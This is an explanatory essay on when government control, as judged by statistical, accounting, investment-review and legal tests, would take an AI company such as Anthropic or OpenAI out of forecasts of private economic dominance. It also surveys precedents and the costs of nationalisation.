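# When government control takes an AI company out of forecasts of private economic power

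## The forecasts and the companies they leave out

An AI company could in principle grow until it accounts for a large share of the world's annual output. Forecasters who estimate the probability of this must first define what counts as a company. A firm that takes orders from a ministry is part of the state for most purposes, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange. Some forecasts of private economic power therefore exclude any company under a government's effective control, meaning that the government can decide the company's main policies, whatever share of it the government owns. A company that only receives subsidies, or that has the state as one of several owners, still counts as private.

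This exclusion matters because governments fund advanced AI, buy it and restrict its sale, and some people expect them to take it over. A forecast that no private company will dominate the world economy can come true either because no company gets that big or because a government is by then running the one that does. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell these outcomes apart.

### The Metaculus question

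The main example is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024). Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events into one "community prediction". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though the test for it varies between forecasts.

The question opened on 23 July 2024 as one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that began the day before as a "focus week". The organisers wanted to know how the world would distribute power after AGI, and whether AGI companies would have "a lot of it? all of it?" The author field is blank in saved copies of the question page, but Will Aldred, then at Metaculus, probably wrote the question. He announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* (2024) and took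 the blame for any gaps in its "admin-created question set". He is also listed, as will_aldred, as the author of a sister question that opened the same day, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

Forecasters on Metaculus have given the dominance question low odds throughout. The community prediction was 7% in February 2025, from 54 forecasters, 3% in July, from 58, and 6% in November, from 70. These changes probably mean little, because the forecasters never agreed closely. The range around the prediction was 2% to 16% in February and 1% to 14% in July. In his announcement, Aldred advised readers of certain long-term questions to look at forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight, but the November page had only one comment. The predictions therefore support little more than the judgment that dominance is unlikely, with a probability in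 single digits.

The probability is also conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction, which is the default assumption for questions in the series. This condition barely changes the crowd's estimate, since in October 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Aldred, however, put his own "p(doom)" at around 60%. If doom means extinction, someone who shares his view should cut an estimate of 6% to about 2.4% to get an unconditional forecast.

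Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve on 1 January 2036. In October 2026, the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If the system arrives in November 2030, the five years will end about two months before the scheduled resolution, but if it arrives in October 2036, they will not end until 2041.

The saved copies do not show the resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether a question ends as yes or no, and no other record of their wording has been found. It is therefore unclear what share of which quantity counts as dominating the world economy, or exactly how the criteria treat government control, subsidy and part ownership. The exclusion described above is the general form of such a rule, not Metaculus' wording, so it is worth reading the live question's criteria before forecasting on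 it.

### Measuring a company against the world

Whatever the threshold, it is usually measured against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything produced in the world in a year, counted without duplication. Revenue, the most convenient measure of a company's size, is not directly comparable with GWP because it does contain duplication.

Suppose customers pay an AI company $100. The AI company pays $60 of that to a cloud provider for computing power, and the cloud provider pays $40 to a chipmaker, which for simplicity buys nothing. The three companies' revenues add up to $200, but customers received only $100 worth of final product. Economists avoid this double counting by using value added, which is revenue minus bought-in inputs. The AI company's value added is $40, the cloud provider's is $20 and the chipmaker's is $40, which add up to $100. GWP is built from value added, so dividing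 the AI company's revenue by GWP credits the company with $100 when it contributed $40.

The error has no upper limit, because a company that buys nearly everything it sells could in theory report revenue larger than GWP while adding very little value. Value added, though, depends on where one company ends and another begins. If the AI company in the example bought the cloud provider, its value added would rise from $40 to $60, even though its customers and sales stayed the same.

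Profit is narrower still, since it also excludes wages and the wear on equipment. It is what the owners have left to spend, which may be closer to what people fear when they worry about private power. One question in the series is about an AI "windfall clause", a company's promise to share its profits once they become extraordinarily large. In October 2026, forecasters gave a 1% chance that such a clause would have come into operation by five years after AGI. Market value is the price investors put on all the profits they expect in future, so dividing it by a single year's GWP compares a stock with a flow.

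The choice among these measures makes a very large difference for today's companies. GWP in 2026 is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. An error of $10 trillion in this round figure would change the shares below by less than a tenth of their value.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion on 31 October, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That is 0.07% of GWP. OpenAI, its closest rival, has not listed, and its figures come from leaks. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources put its annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. That is 0.04% of GWP, which brings the two companies' total to about 0.11%. This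 total is a little rough because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently, as The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* pointed out.

Measuring by value added instead of revenue lowers the share further. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. If Anthropic bought all of that computing from others, its value added was at most $7.3 billion before deducting its other purchases, and its revenue overstated its contribution by a factor of about 2.2.

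In 2025, Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a value added of minus $2.7 billion. National accountants would arrive at a higher figure, because they treat research as an investment that a company makes for itself and add its value to the company's output. They would probably count much of the cost of training models this way. Revenue would still overstate the company's contribution, since a company can look like a growing share of the world economy on revenue while its suppliers do most of the producing.

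| Measure for Anthropic | Amount | Share of a GWP of $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Market value at first close, with stock options and similar securities | $1.8 trillion | 1.5% |
| Market value at first close, existing shares only | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| Revenue, yearly rate at end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.07% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 doubled | $32.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Value added, first half of 2026 doubled (upper limit by simple subtraction) | $14.7 billion | 0.01% |
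| Operating result, first half of 2026 doubled | loss of $1.4 billion | below zero |

The market values come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, which also recorded that the larger of the two had briefly passed $2 trillion earlier the same day. A measure that can fall by a tenth within a day is a poor basis for judging who dominates the world. Net profit would be no better. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributed $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes whose value rose with the company's. OpenAI's losses are more ordinary. It lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion, according to reports collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*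 (2026).

These numbers also vary in quality. American securities rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a filing like Anthropic's, including the 2025 figures. Half-year and quarterly figures normally don't get a full audit, and a yearly rate is a recent period's figure scaled up to a year. These differences don't change the conclusion that both companies are tiny compared with the world economy.

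Suppose a company counts as dominant once its revenue equals half of GWP. The threshold is illustrative, and revenue is a generous measure. Anthropic would have to grow about 740-fold to reach it. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and at that pace it would get there in two and a half years. But growth is already slowing (revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after more than 140% the quarter before), and no company can keep multiplying its sales once its customers run out of money. Whether a company could become dominant therefore depends on whether AGI makes the economy itself grow much faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which explores growth that keeps accelerating, judged a single company outgrowing everyone else less likely than a country doing so, "but strikingly plausible". Metaculus forecasters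 seem to expect slower growth. Their central estimate for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which is fast by historical standards but hardly enough for one company to outproduce everyone else.

### From private company to state agency

Governments would try to influence a company on its way to such a size. The table lists the instruments available to them, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

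| Instrument | What the government does |
|---|---|
| None | It taxes and regulates the company as it does any other. |
| Subsidy, contract or guarantee | It gives the company money, buys from it, or promises to cover its debts or losses. |
| Shareholding | It owns part of the company and votes its shares as other investors do. |
| Golden share | It holds a share with special rights, such as a veto, out of proportion to its size. |
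| Release permission | It requires the company to get approval before selling or publishing a model. |
| Forced production | It orders the company by law to supply goods or services, or to put government orders first. |
| Soft nationalisation | It directs the company through rules, contracts and pressure while ownership stays private. |
| Government-led programme | It sets a project's goals and budget and decides how to use the results, even where private contractors do the work. |
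| Nationalisation | It takes over the company, or the power to run it. |
| State agency | It does the work itself, with public employees. |

In the United States the main legal basis for forced production is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of others and support industries needed for defence.

The order is rough because control of a company does not always match ownership. Anthropic's seven founders, who are private citizens, hold about 10% of the company, but a majority vote among them directs a single special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power over key corporate matters. A government with the same share could decide a great deal while owning almost none of the company, so the exclusion is based on control, regardless of the size of the stake.

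Other forecasts draw the line between private and government-controlled companies differently. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, hosts several questions on the subject. In one, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, "hard" nationalisation requires the US government to hold a majority of the ownership and votes, or to run the company in nearly every respect. "Soft" nationalisation requires meeting a condition in at least two of three areas, which are management, operations and finance. One financial condition is a government stake above 25% of the voting shares, and one operational condition is a duty to follow federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's standard. A company that had to follow such rules and was 26% government-owned by voting shares would therefore count as softly nationalised. Under the exclusion it would most likely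 still count as private, since neither the stake nor the rules would let the government decide the company's main policies.

Another question on Manifold rules out a relationship that only resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, a government investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project is enough to qualify. *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted five forms of US government-led project: a consortium, a single private contractor, a government laboratory, a nationalised company, and a private company under legal compulsion. The last form includes a company that builds advanced AI because a court could punish it for refusing, even if its shareholders still own it and its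 board still runs everything else.

These definitions serve different purposes and none of them is wrong. But a forecaster who carries a probability from one to another, say from soft nationalisation to the exclusion, will change which companies count without noticing. An ordinary private company clearly counts and a state agency clearly doesn't, but every case between them needs an argument, and many of the likely outcomes are in between. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would be part of a government project. A corporation that succeeded would still have to deal with its government afterwards. At what point does a company stop being private for a forecast of economic dominance?

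## How to tell who controls a company

Official statisticians regularly have to decide whether a government controls a company, because they need to know which companies' debts to include in the government's debt. Their rules are based on control, as the exclusion is, because if they went by ownership alone, a government could hide its borrowing in a company it ran but did not own. Accountants, investment regulators and judges use their own tests, which sometimes produce different results for the same company.

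### The statisticians' rules

Most countries compile their economic statistics according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual. The UN Economic and Social Council formally approved the latest edition in June 2025 in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The previous edition dates from 2008.

Under the UN Statistics Division's draft of the new edition's chapter on institutions, a corporation is public if a government controls it, directly or through other public bodies. Control means "the ability to determine the general corporate policy of the corporation", which covers its key financial and operating policies. The final wording is probably very close to the draft, since the Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* recorded no substantive issues with this chapter.

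Under the definition, laws that apply to all companies, or to a whole industry, do not amount to control of any one company, so requiring every AI developer to report safety incidents does not give a government control of any of them. But a government can control a company without managing its daily work or its experts' judgments. In the draft's example, engineers at a company that certifies aircraft decide whether each aircraft passes, but the company can still be public if the government sets the airworthiness criteria. Similarly, an AI company whose researchers chose their own methods could be public if ministers set its goals and budget.

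Statisticians look mainly at eight indicators of control. The manual words some indicators much more firmly than others but has no scoring system, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of its wording.

| Indicator | When it points to control | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | Public bodies together hold more than half of the votes. | Normally |
| Board | The government can appoint or remove most of the directors. | Usually |
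| Key executives | The government chooses the chief executive, chair or finance director, and its hold on the board is weak. | Sometimes |
| Key committees | Public members form a majority on committees that set the main policies. | Sometimes |
| Golden share | Its special rights let the government decide general policy, in circumstances that already exist. | Only if the rights go this far |
| Regulation | The rules are so tight that they dictate how the company does business. | Only at this extreme |
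| Dominant customer | The company sells only to public bodies and could not choose other customers. | Only if it has no choice |
| Lending | The government's conditions are stricter than a bank's would be for a healthy company, or nobody else would lend. | Seldom |

Votes and board appointments come first because they give control over most other decisions. Someone who can replace the directors, for example, does not need a separate right to set the budget. Appointments can be enough even without shares. The Office for National Statistics, which decides such cases in the United Kingdom, found the country's environmental watchdog to be under public control because ministers appoint its whole board. The indicators often overlap. For Britain's National Wealth Fund, a state investment fund, the Office for National Statistics cited both the Treasury's sole ownership of the shares and its rights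 to appoint, veto and remove directors.

The weaker indicators usually matter in combination. Suppose a government lends an AI company $50 billion when no bank will, buys most of what it sells, and fills half the seats on the committee that approves new models. The company may simply be a risky borrower with one large customer and some well-connected advisers. But the combination could still leave it with little to decide for itself, so statisticians would have to consider all three facts together. The manual allows this kind of judgment as long as similar cases get similar answers.

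A company's freedom to walk away is strong evidence that the government does not control it. If it can decide for itself whether to take public money or deal with a public body, it is not under that body's control, however much money is involved. Staying in a heavily regulated industry also suggests that a company is independent, because it could leave. This reasoning works well for a builder that can turn down a government contract and build something else, but less well for a company that only develops advanced AI, which would have to close to leave the regulated business.

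The rules also deal with powers that a government has but rarely uses. Statisticians should go by what the government can do under normal conditions, leaving aside wars, civil disorder and natural disasters. This matters for AI because most governments have emergency powers over industry, and if those powers counted as control, no large company in those countries would be classed as private.

The version of the 2008 edition that the UN Statistics Division sent for approval already had all eight indicators, in nearly the same words. The rules for other investors changed more. Under the 2008 edition, a foreign investor with less than half of the shares could count as controlling a company through, for example, its board. The 2025 draft generally requires more than 50% of the votes for private and foreign investors, and keeps the broader list for governments. This difference seems sensible,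 because a government can pass laws and issue orders, which an ordinary shareholder can't.

After finding that a body is public, statisticians ask whether it sells at market prices. The UN Statistics Division calls bodies that do "public corporations" and puts the rest in general government. CalMac, a ferry operator owned by the Scottish government, moved from one group to the other in October 2025, after ministers gave it a contract without competition, but it was under public control throughout. An AI company under government control could also keep selling subscriptions at commercial prices, so selling at those prices does not show that a company is private.

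### Companies that changed category without a sale

A government can control a company without owning shares in it. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, was a company "limited by guarantee", so it had members instead of shareholders, and the government had promised to cover its debts. British statisticians treated it as private until September 2014, when they moved it into central government under new European rules based on the 2008 SNA. The reclassification involved no sale and did not affect the trains, but it added more than £30 billion to public debt. Under the 2008 rules, a government controls a non-profit body if it openly accepts most of the body's financial risk. The same issue would arise if a government promised to pay an AI company's debts, although the rule for ordinary corporations is less strict.

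Statisticians have reclassified English housing associations, which are non-profit landlords, twice. In October 2015 they classed them as public, with effect from July 2008, because a 2008 law had given the state powers over their management, their constitutions and the sale of their homes. This moved about £60 billion of debt into the public sector. Parliament then removed many of these powers and cut local councils' influence over the associations' boards, and in November 2017 statisticians classed the associations as private again. Both changes were due to changes in government control, while the associations' tenants, homes and debts stayed largely the same.

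British Steel is a closer match for what might happen to an AI company, because it was an ordinary business with a private owner, the Chinese company Jingye. On 12 April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law to keep the company's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe running. Jingye kept its shares, but according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *British Steel* (2025), the law let the government direct the company's board and workforce, ensure workers were paid, and order raw materials.

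Two months later, the Office for National Statistics classed British Steel as a public corporation, with effect from the day the law was passed. It did not say which indicator decided the case, but it was most likely the power to direct the board. The government took ownership only in July 2026, under a second law (BCIS, *Bringing British Steel into public ownership is practical but carries risks*, 2026), so British Steel counted as a public corporation for fifteen months while it was still privately owned.

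British Steel could have returned to private control without a sale. In February 2026 the government was still negotiating with Jingye and promised to end its directions to the company once they had found a solution (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials were still on site in May, and the government had by then provided about £484 million for materials, salaries and similar costs (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

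This decision is consistent with the rule about normal conditions, even though the law was a response to an emergency, because the law gave the government a power it could use every day without going back to Parliament. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company if a crisis led to a similar law. The company would be private until the law passed, even if everyone knew that the government could pass it, and would then probably not be private for as long as the power lasted.

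Tata Steel UK is a harder case. In September 2024 the government agreed to grant the company up to £499.8 million towards an electric furnace at Port Talbot, in Wales. The Office for National Statistics decided in March 2026 that the grant's conditions put the company under public control from the day of the agreement, even though the government had not bought it or taken power to run its furnaces. The conditions restricted the company's financing, imposed duties towards its workforce, and covered the regeneration and disposal of surplus land.

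A forecaster should hesitate before copying this decision. Under the exclusion, a company that only receives a subsidy still counts as private, and most large subsidies have conditions. The statisticians' view is defensible, because limits on borrowing can affect a company's strategy. But a government can restrict borrowing and the disposal of spare land without choosing the company's products, customers or prices, which are what most people have in mind when they ask who runs a company. An AI company with a similar grant for a data centre might be classified as public in the national accounts but still count as private under the exclusion.

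The long delay in announcing official classifications is another reason for caution. Tata Steel UK had been in the public sector for 18 months before anyone announced it, and the housing associations for seven years. A forecast question that relied on these classifications could close with an answer that later turned out to be wrong.

A company can also leave the public sector by changing its governing documents. The Canal and River Trust, a charity that runs waterways in England and Wales, became private from 17 October 2023, when it adopted new articles of association, the document that sets out how it is governed. It remains the only body that can license boats on its waterways, and the Office for National Statistics treats the licence fee as a tax. A private body can therefore have a legal monopoly and collect a tax, as long as the government does not decide its general policy.

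### Accountants, investment reviewers and judges

Accountants decide whose accounts should include a company by asking who controls it. Under IFRS 10, the main international standard for businesses, an investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, stands to gain or lose as those returns vary, and can use its power to change them. In one of the standard's examples, an investor holds 48% of the votes, while thousands of others hold less than 1% each and don't act together. The investor has power because in practice nobody can outvote it.

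The test requires a link between power and returns to account for people who manage other people's money. A fund manager that acts for its clients and earns an ordinary fee is their agent, even if it makes every decision about a company, so the company doesn't belong in the manager's accounts.

IPSAS 35, the equivalent standard for governments, replaces returns with "benefits", which can be non-financial. A government that keeps a steelworks open at a loss to secure the supply of steel still gets a benefit. Governments rarely take over a company without some policy goal, so they meet this condition very easily, and whether they control the company depends mostly on whether they have power over it. Neither ordinary regulation nor a company's financial dependence on the state is normally enough to give that power. The resemblance to the SNA is partly deliberate. The IMF's *Government/Public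 Sector/Private Sector—Delineation Issues*, a paper on aligning the two systems, treats a shared definition of control as an important aim.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines deals that could threaten national security, finds control much more easily. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*, control is the power to decide important matters in a company, "whether or not exercised" and by almost any means, such as a special share or an informal arrangement. The regulation lists ten such matters, including selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, approving the budget, choosing new lines of business, appointing senior managers and handling secret technical information.

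Its worked examples show how little the size of a stake matters:

| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, and standard protections for minority shareholders | No |
| 20% | Some standard protections, and a binding promise to stay passive | No |

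Minority shareholders' standard protections include the right to block a sale of the whole company and the right to buy new shares so that their stake doesn't shrink. These rights stop the majority from cheating them but don't let them run the company.

Several investors can also have control at once. For example, a partner who holds 2% of a partnership and makes all its decisions controls it alone. If the other two partners, with 49% each, gain a veto over major investments and the right to choose the partnership's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

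This low bar suits CFIUS, which wants to look at risky deals before they happen, because a finding of control only allows a review. The same bar would exclude too many companies from a forecast. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, it gave Washington a golden share and the power to block transfers of production and jobs out of the country (Fortune, 2025). If a foreign investor held such a power, CFIUS might well call it control, since moving production facilities is on its list. Fortune judged that Washington's power fell short of the "total control" President Trump had claimed. Under the SNA, it would count as control only if it let the government decide the company's general policy.

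American courts disagree about how much weight to give formal rights. Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies, and its judges often have to decide whether a shareholder without a majority controls a company. A formal test depends on specific rights, such as a fixed share of the votes, while a functional test depends on who gets their way in practice. Laster (2026), in *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, traced the functional approach back to at least 1912 and described the formal one as a recent innovation. But critics of the functional approach helped change Delaware law, which now defines a controlling shareholder in formal terms. To count as controlling, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board needs at least a third of the votes, along with managerial authority.

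The results of formal tests are easier to predict, which helps people planning a deal or settling a bet. But a test that requires a controlling shareholder would miss too many cases of government control. The British government owned no shares in British Steel when it was directing the board, so it could not have met this test.

### What prediction markets mean by control

Prediction markets need a definition of control that anyone can apply from news reports. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money on events, has a contract that pays out if the US government "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030, according to the contract summary on Octagon AI. The summary does not define operational control. In ordinary use the phrase suggests running daily operations, which the SNA does not require. A government that chose the chief executive and set the strategy,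 but left operations to the staff, would control the company under the SNA definition but perhaps not under Kalshi's contract. The contract is broader than the SNA definition in another way, because it also covers a government that takes over one project and leaves the rest of the company alone.

Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires "direct managerial authority", which need not be complete but must be "dominant". A board with a majority of government officers acting in that role would count. So would credible reports that the government consistently directed the chief executive's major decisions or successfully pressed for them. An FBI raid would not count. Neither would a special contract to use Anthropic's models, because it would give the government access to the technology but no authority over the company.

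This wording is good at catching informal pressure, which doesn't appear in a company's articles. But it relies on reports of what officials did, so it could miss a power that a government held but had not used. The question also covers events that have little to do with effective control. It would resolve as yes if the National Security Agency copied Claude, even though Anthropic's board could go on running the company as before.

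A related Manifold question, *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, comes closest to the SNA's definition of control. It counts the power to override the board and executives on core business decisions, or on the development or deployment of models, but excludes ordinary regulation, investigations and contract enforcement. However, it also resolves as no if Anthropic "remains a private entity". A repeat of the British Steel case would give the government the power to override while leaving the company in private hands, so forecasters would have to guess which criterion the person resolving the question thought more important.

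Nathan Young's Manifold question with separate tests for hard and soft nationalisation avoids some of this vagueness by listing conditions. Without majority ownership, hard nationalisation requires comprehensive control, such as when most of these four conditions hold: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the products. This is a very high bar, because a government that appointed every executive and director could decide everything the company did while meeting only one of the four.

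The bar for soft nationalisation is much lower. A federal licence for large training runs, together with a special share with a veto over major decisions, would be enough. The text also mistakenly applies the list of conditions to "OpenAI", although the question covers several companies. On a literal reading, the soft nationalisation of Google DeepMind could depend on what happened to OpenAI, though most forecasters will surely not read it that way.

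### Four questions to ask

These tests suggest four questions that work for an AI company, whichever instrument a government is using:

1. Who appoints and removes the leaders?
2. Who decides what is trained, released and sold, and at what price?
3. Who can override the board?
4. Who receives the profit?

A government that can appoint and remove most of the directors nearly always has control, even if it has never used the power, because directors it can remove have a reason to follow its wishes. A single seat on a board of seven gives it much less control. The right to appoint also needs to last. Under the SNA, if a government chooses the first directors but not their replacements, the company stops being public when the first directors' terms end.

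The question about training, release, sales and prices applies "general corporate policy" to an AI company. Such a company spends much of its money on training, its release decisions determine which products exist, and its sales and prices determine how large it becomes. To control the company, the government needs a say over most of these decisions. Many regulated companies can't set their own prices, and the SNA accepts that a government can control a company's prices without controlling the company.

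Vetoes are hard to classify. A government that can block a release has not decided what the company will build. But if a company repeatedly has three models ready, and each time the government blocks the two that the company wants to sell and allows the one that the army wants, the government is in effect choosing. It therefore helps to ask how many real options the company has left after a veto.

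The question about overriding the board covers cases like British Steel, where the owner and directors stay in place but someone else can give them orders. To count, this power has to be broad and usable now, without a new law. A court that makes a company obey a law overrides its board in a sense, but this doesn't count because the court is applying a rule that binds other companies too.

Any one of these three powers can give a government control of a company if the power is broad and the government can use it at will. When a government has only limited forms of all three, control depends on how much the company can still decide for itself, and careful people will sometimes disagree. British Steel was clearly under government control from April 2025, because the government could direct its board. Tata Steel UK looks private on this test because none of the published grant conditions let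 the government choose its leaders or products, though the limits on its financing make this arguable.

A right to a share of a company's profit is not a right to make its decisions. The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a financial interest in every profitable American company but does not let it run any of them. Raising the tax to 80% for a single AI company would leave the company much less to spend, but its directors could still choose what to build and sell. A government can also control a company without having a right to its profit. At British Steel, the state gave the orders and paid many of the bills, while Jingye, as the shareholder, kept the formal claim on any profit.

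Who receives a company's profit is still useful evidence of who controls it. Shares usually carry votes as well as dividends, so a government that receives most of the profit may well have the votes too, and the votes are worth checking. A government could also use a special tax as a threat, lowering it whenever the company obeyed. The government might then have control, but it would come from deciding what the company trained and sold rather than from receiving the money.

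Someone worried about private power might object that money is a large part of what makes a dominant company dangerous. Suppose an AI company produced half the world's output and paid all its profit to a government, while its directors made every decision. Under the exclusion, it would count as private, so a forecast of private dominance could come true. Yet the government, rather than the owners, would have an enormous fortune to spend on politics, media or other companies.

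## Nationalisation and full state ownership

A government that wanted to control an AI company's decisions as well as take its profit could nationalise the whole company or take over only the power to run it. The US government did the latter in 2008, when it took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but left their shares with private investors. This example comes from the background notes to Manifold's play-money market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*.

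In September 2025, traders in that market saw a 23% chance that the US government would take "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before 2029. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) also considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects states to gain influence in smaller steps.

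### How the United States could take over a company

The simplest route is an agreed purchase, in which the government negotiates a price with the company's board and shareholders. Congress would have to pass a law specifically allowing an agency to acquire the company. It would also have to provide the money, because under the Constitution only Congress can release funds from the Treasury. Courts would have little role unless shareholders sued over the price. Anthropic's founders could block a purchase, though, because their special share would let them outvote a buyer who had acquired every ordinary share on the stock exchange.

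Owners can't refuse a compulsory purchase, but the Fifth Amendment entitles them to "just compensation", which normally means the market value on the day of the taking. The president needs legal authority to take a company, and the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 because he lacked it. Congress doesn't have to settle the price in advance. Owners can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Treasury pays the court's awards from a permanent fund. The state could therefore run a company for years before the price was settled. The company would be excluded from forecasts of private economic power from the day the government took charge, whatever happened in court afterwards.

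In a rescue, a failing company accepts the state as an owner because nobody else will put in enough money. In 2008, Congress created a $700 billion fund for troubled financial institutions, and the US government used it to save General Motors after a bill to help carmakers failed in the Senate. The government's power to make new commitments from the fund ended in 2010, and that same year Congress put limits on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to single companies. A rescue of an AI company would therefore probably need a new law, passed quickly. If the company went through bankruptcy, as General Motors did, a judge would also have to approve the deal.

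In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in The Guardian that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the market judged them financially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Rescuing a failing company is much cheaper than buying a healthy one, because its shareholders may lose everything before the state takes over.

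The last route is conservatorship, in which a regulator runs a company while the shareholders keep their shares. The government pays no purchase price, but it may have to cover the company's losses. In July 2008 Congress gave the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this power and barred courts from interfering with its decisions as conservator. The regulator used the power about six weeks later. Shareholders can still win damages. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld their award of about $812 million over a 2012 arrangement that sent the companies' profits to the Treasury, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* (2026).

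No American regulator can put an AI developer into conservatorship today. If Congress created such a power, the developer's shareholders would probably have a better claim to compensation than the shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had. Those shareholders had invested in companies that Congress set up and had regulated closely for decades.

### What one AI developer would cost

Anthropic is the easiest company to price because its shares trade on an exchange. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on their first day. At that price, the company was worth about $1.8 trillion, including stock options and similar securities, which a buyer of the whole company would also have to pay for. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 financial year, so the purchase would cost about 26% of a year's federal spending.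 That is also about as much as Congress approves each year for defence and all the other programmes it funds through annual votes.

Buyers of listed companies usually have to offer more than the market price. With a 30% premium, the cost would be $2.3 trillion, a third of a year's spending. OpenAI would be cheaper, at 18% of a year's spending before any premium. It raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). This valuation is less certain than Anthropic's, since The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from OpenAI.

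The government would get a valuable asset in return, but it would have to borrow nearly all of the money, and interest on $1.8 trillion at 4% would cost $72 billion a year. Anthropic's operations were also still losing money, and it had promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A new owner would have to honour those contracts, renegotiate them or let the company default.

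A purchase on this scale has no recent precedent. Nicholas Mulder, a professor at Cornell, estimates that governments around the world have taken over half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020, according to a Reuters column from June 2026. Buying Anthropic alone would cost more than three times that.

The price would also rise as a company approached the size in the forecasts. Suppose its yearly revenue reached $60 trillion, half of today's gross world product, with a tenth of that as profit, and investors valued the company at 20 times its yearly profit. It would be worth $120 trillion, or 17 times what the federal government now spends in a year. Tax revenue would grow too, but probably not enough for the government to afford the company at market value. A government that wanted to own a future dominant company would have to buy it early or wait for a crisis. Later, it would be far cheaper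 to take control without buying the company, as the United States once did with its railways.

### The railways, 1917–1920

On 28 December 1917, during the First World War, the US government took over the country's main railways, which were so congested that war supplies could not reach the ports. President Wilson could act at once because a 1916 law let him take over transport in wartime. In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation, a yearly rent based on each railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government never owned any part of the companies, and it handed the railways back on 1 March 1920.

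The government nevertheless had full control. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, became director general of the railways. In May 1918 he relieved the railway presidents of their operating duties and appointed federal managers who answered to him. He also raised freight rates by 25%. The companies' boards still existed, but they could not overrule him and had little to do beyond collecting the rent and looking after their shareholders. The government kept whatever the railways earned above the rent and covered any shortfall. On the four questions, the state chose the leaders, decided services and prices, and could override the boards, while the owners received a fixed income. A forecast about private companies in 1919 would have had to exclude these railways.

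The same rent formula would work badly for an AI developer, because a rent based on past operating income could be zero for a loss-making company, however highly investors valued it. The owners would surely sue, and a court would have to decide what a few years of control over a fast-growing company were worth.

### General Motors, 2009–2013

General Motors is the opposite case, because the government owned most of the company and promised not to run it. The carmaker went bankrupt on 1 June 2009, and a new company bought its best assets in July. The two companies together received more than $50 billion in federal aid, and the Treasury got 60.8% of the new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014).

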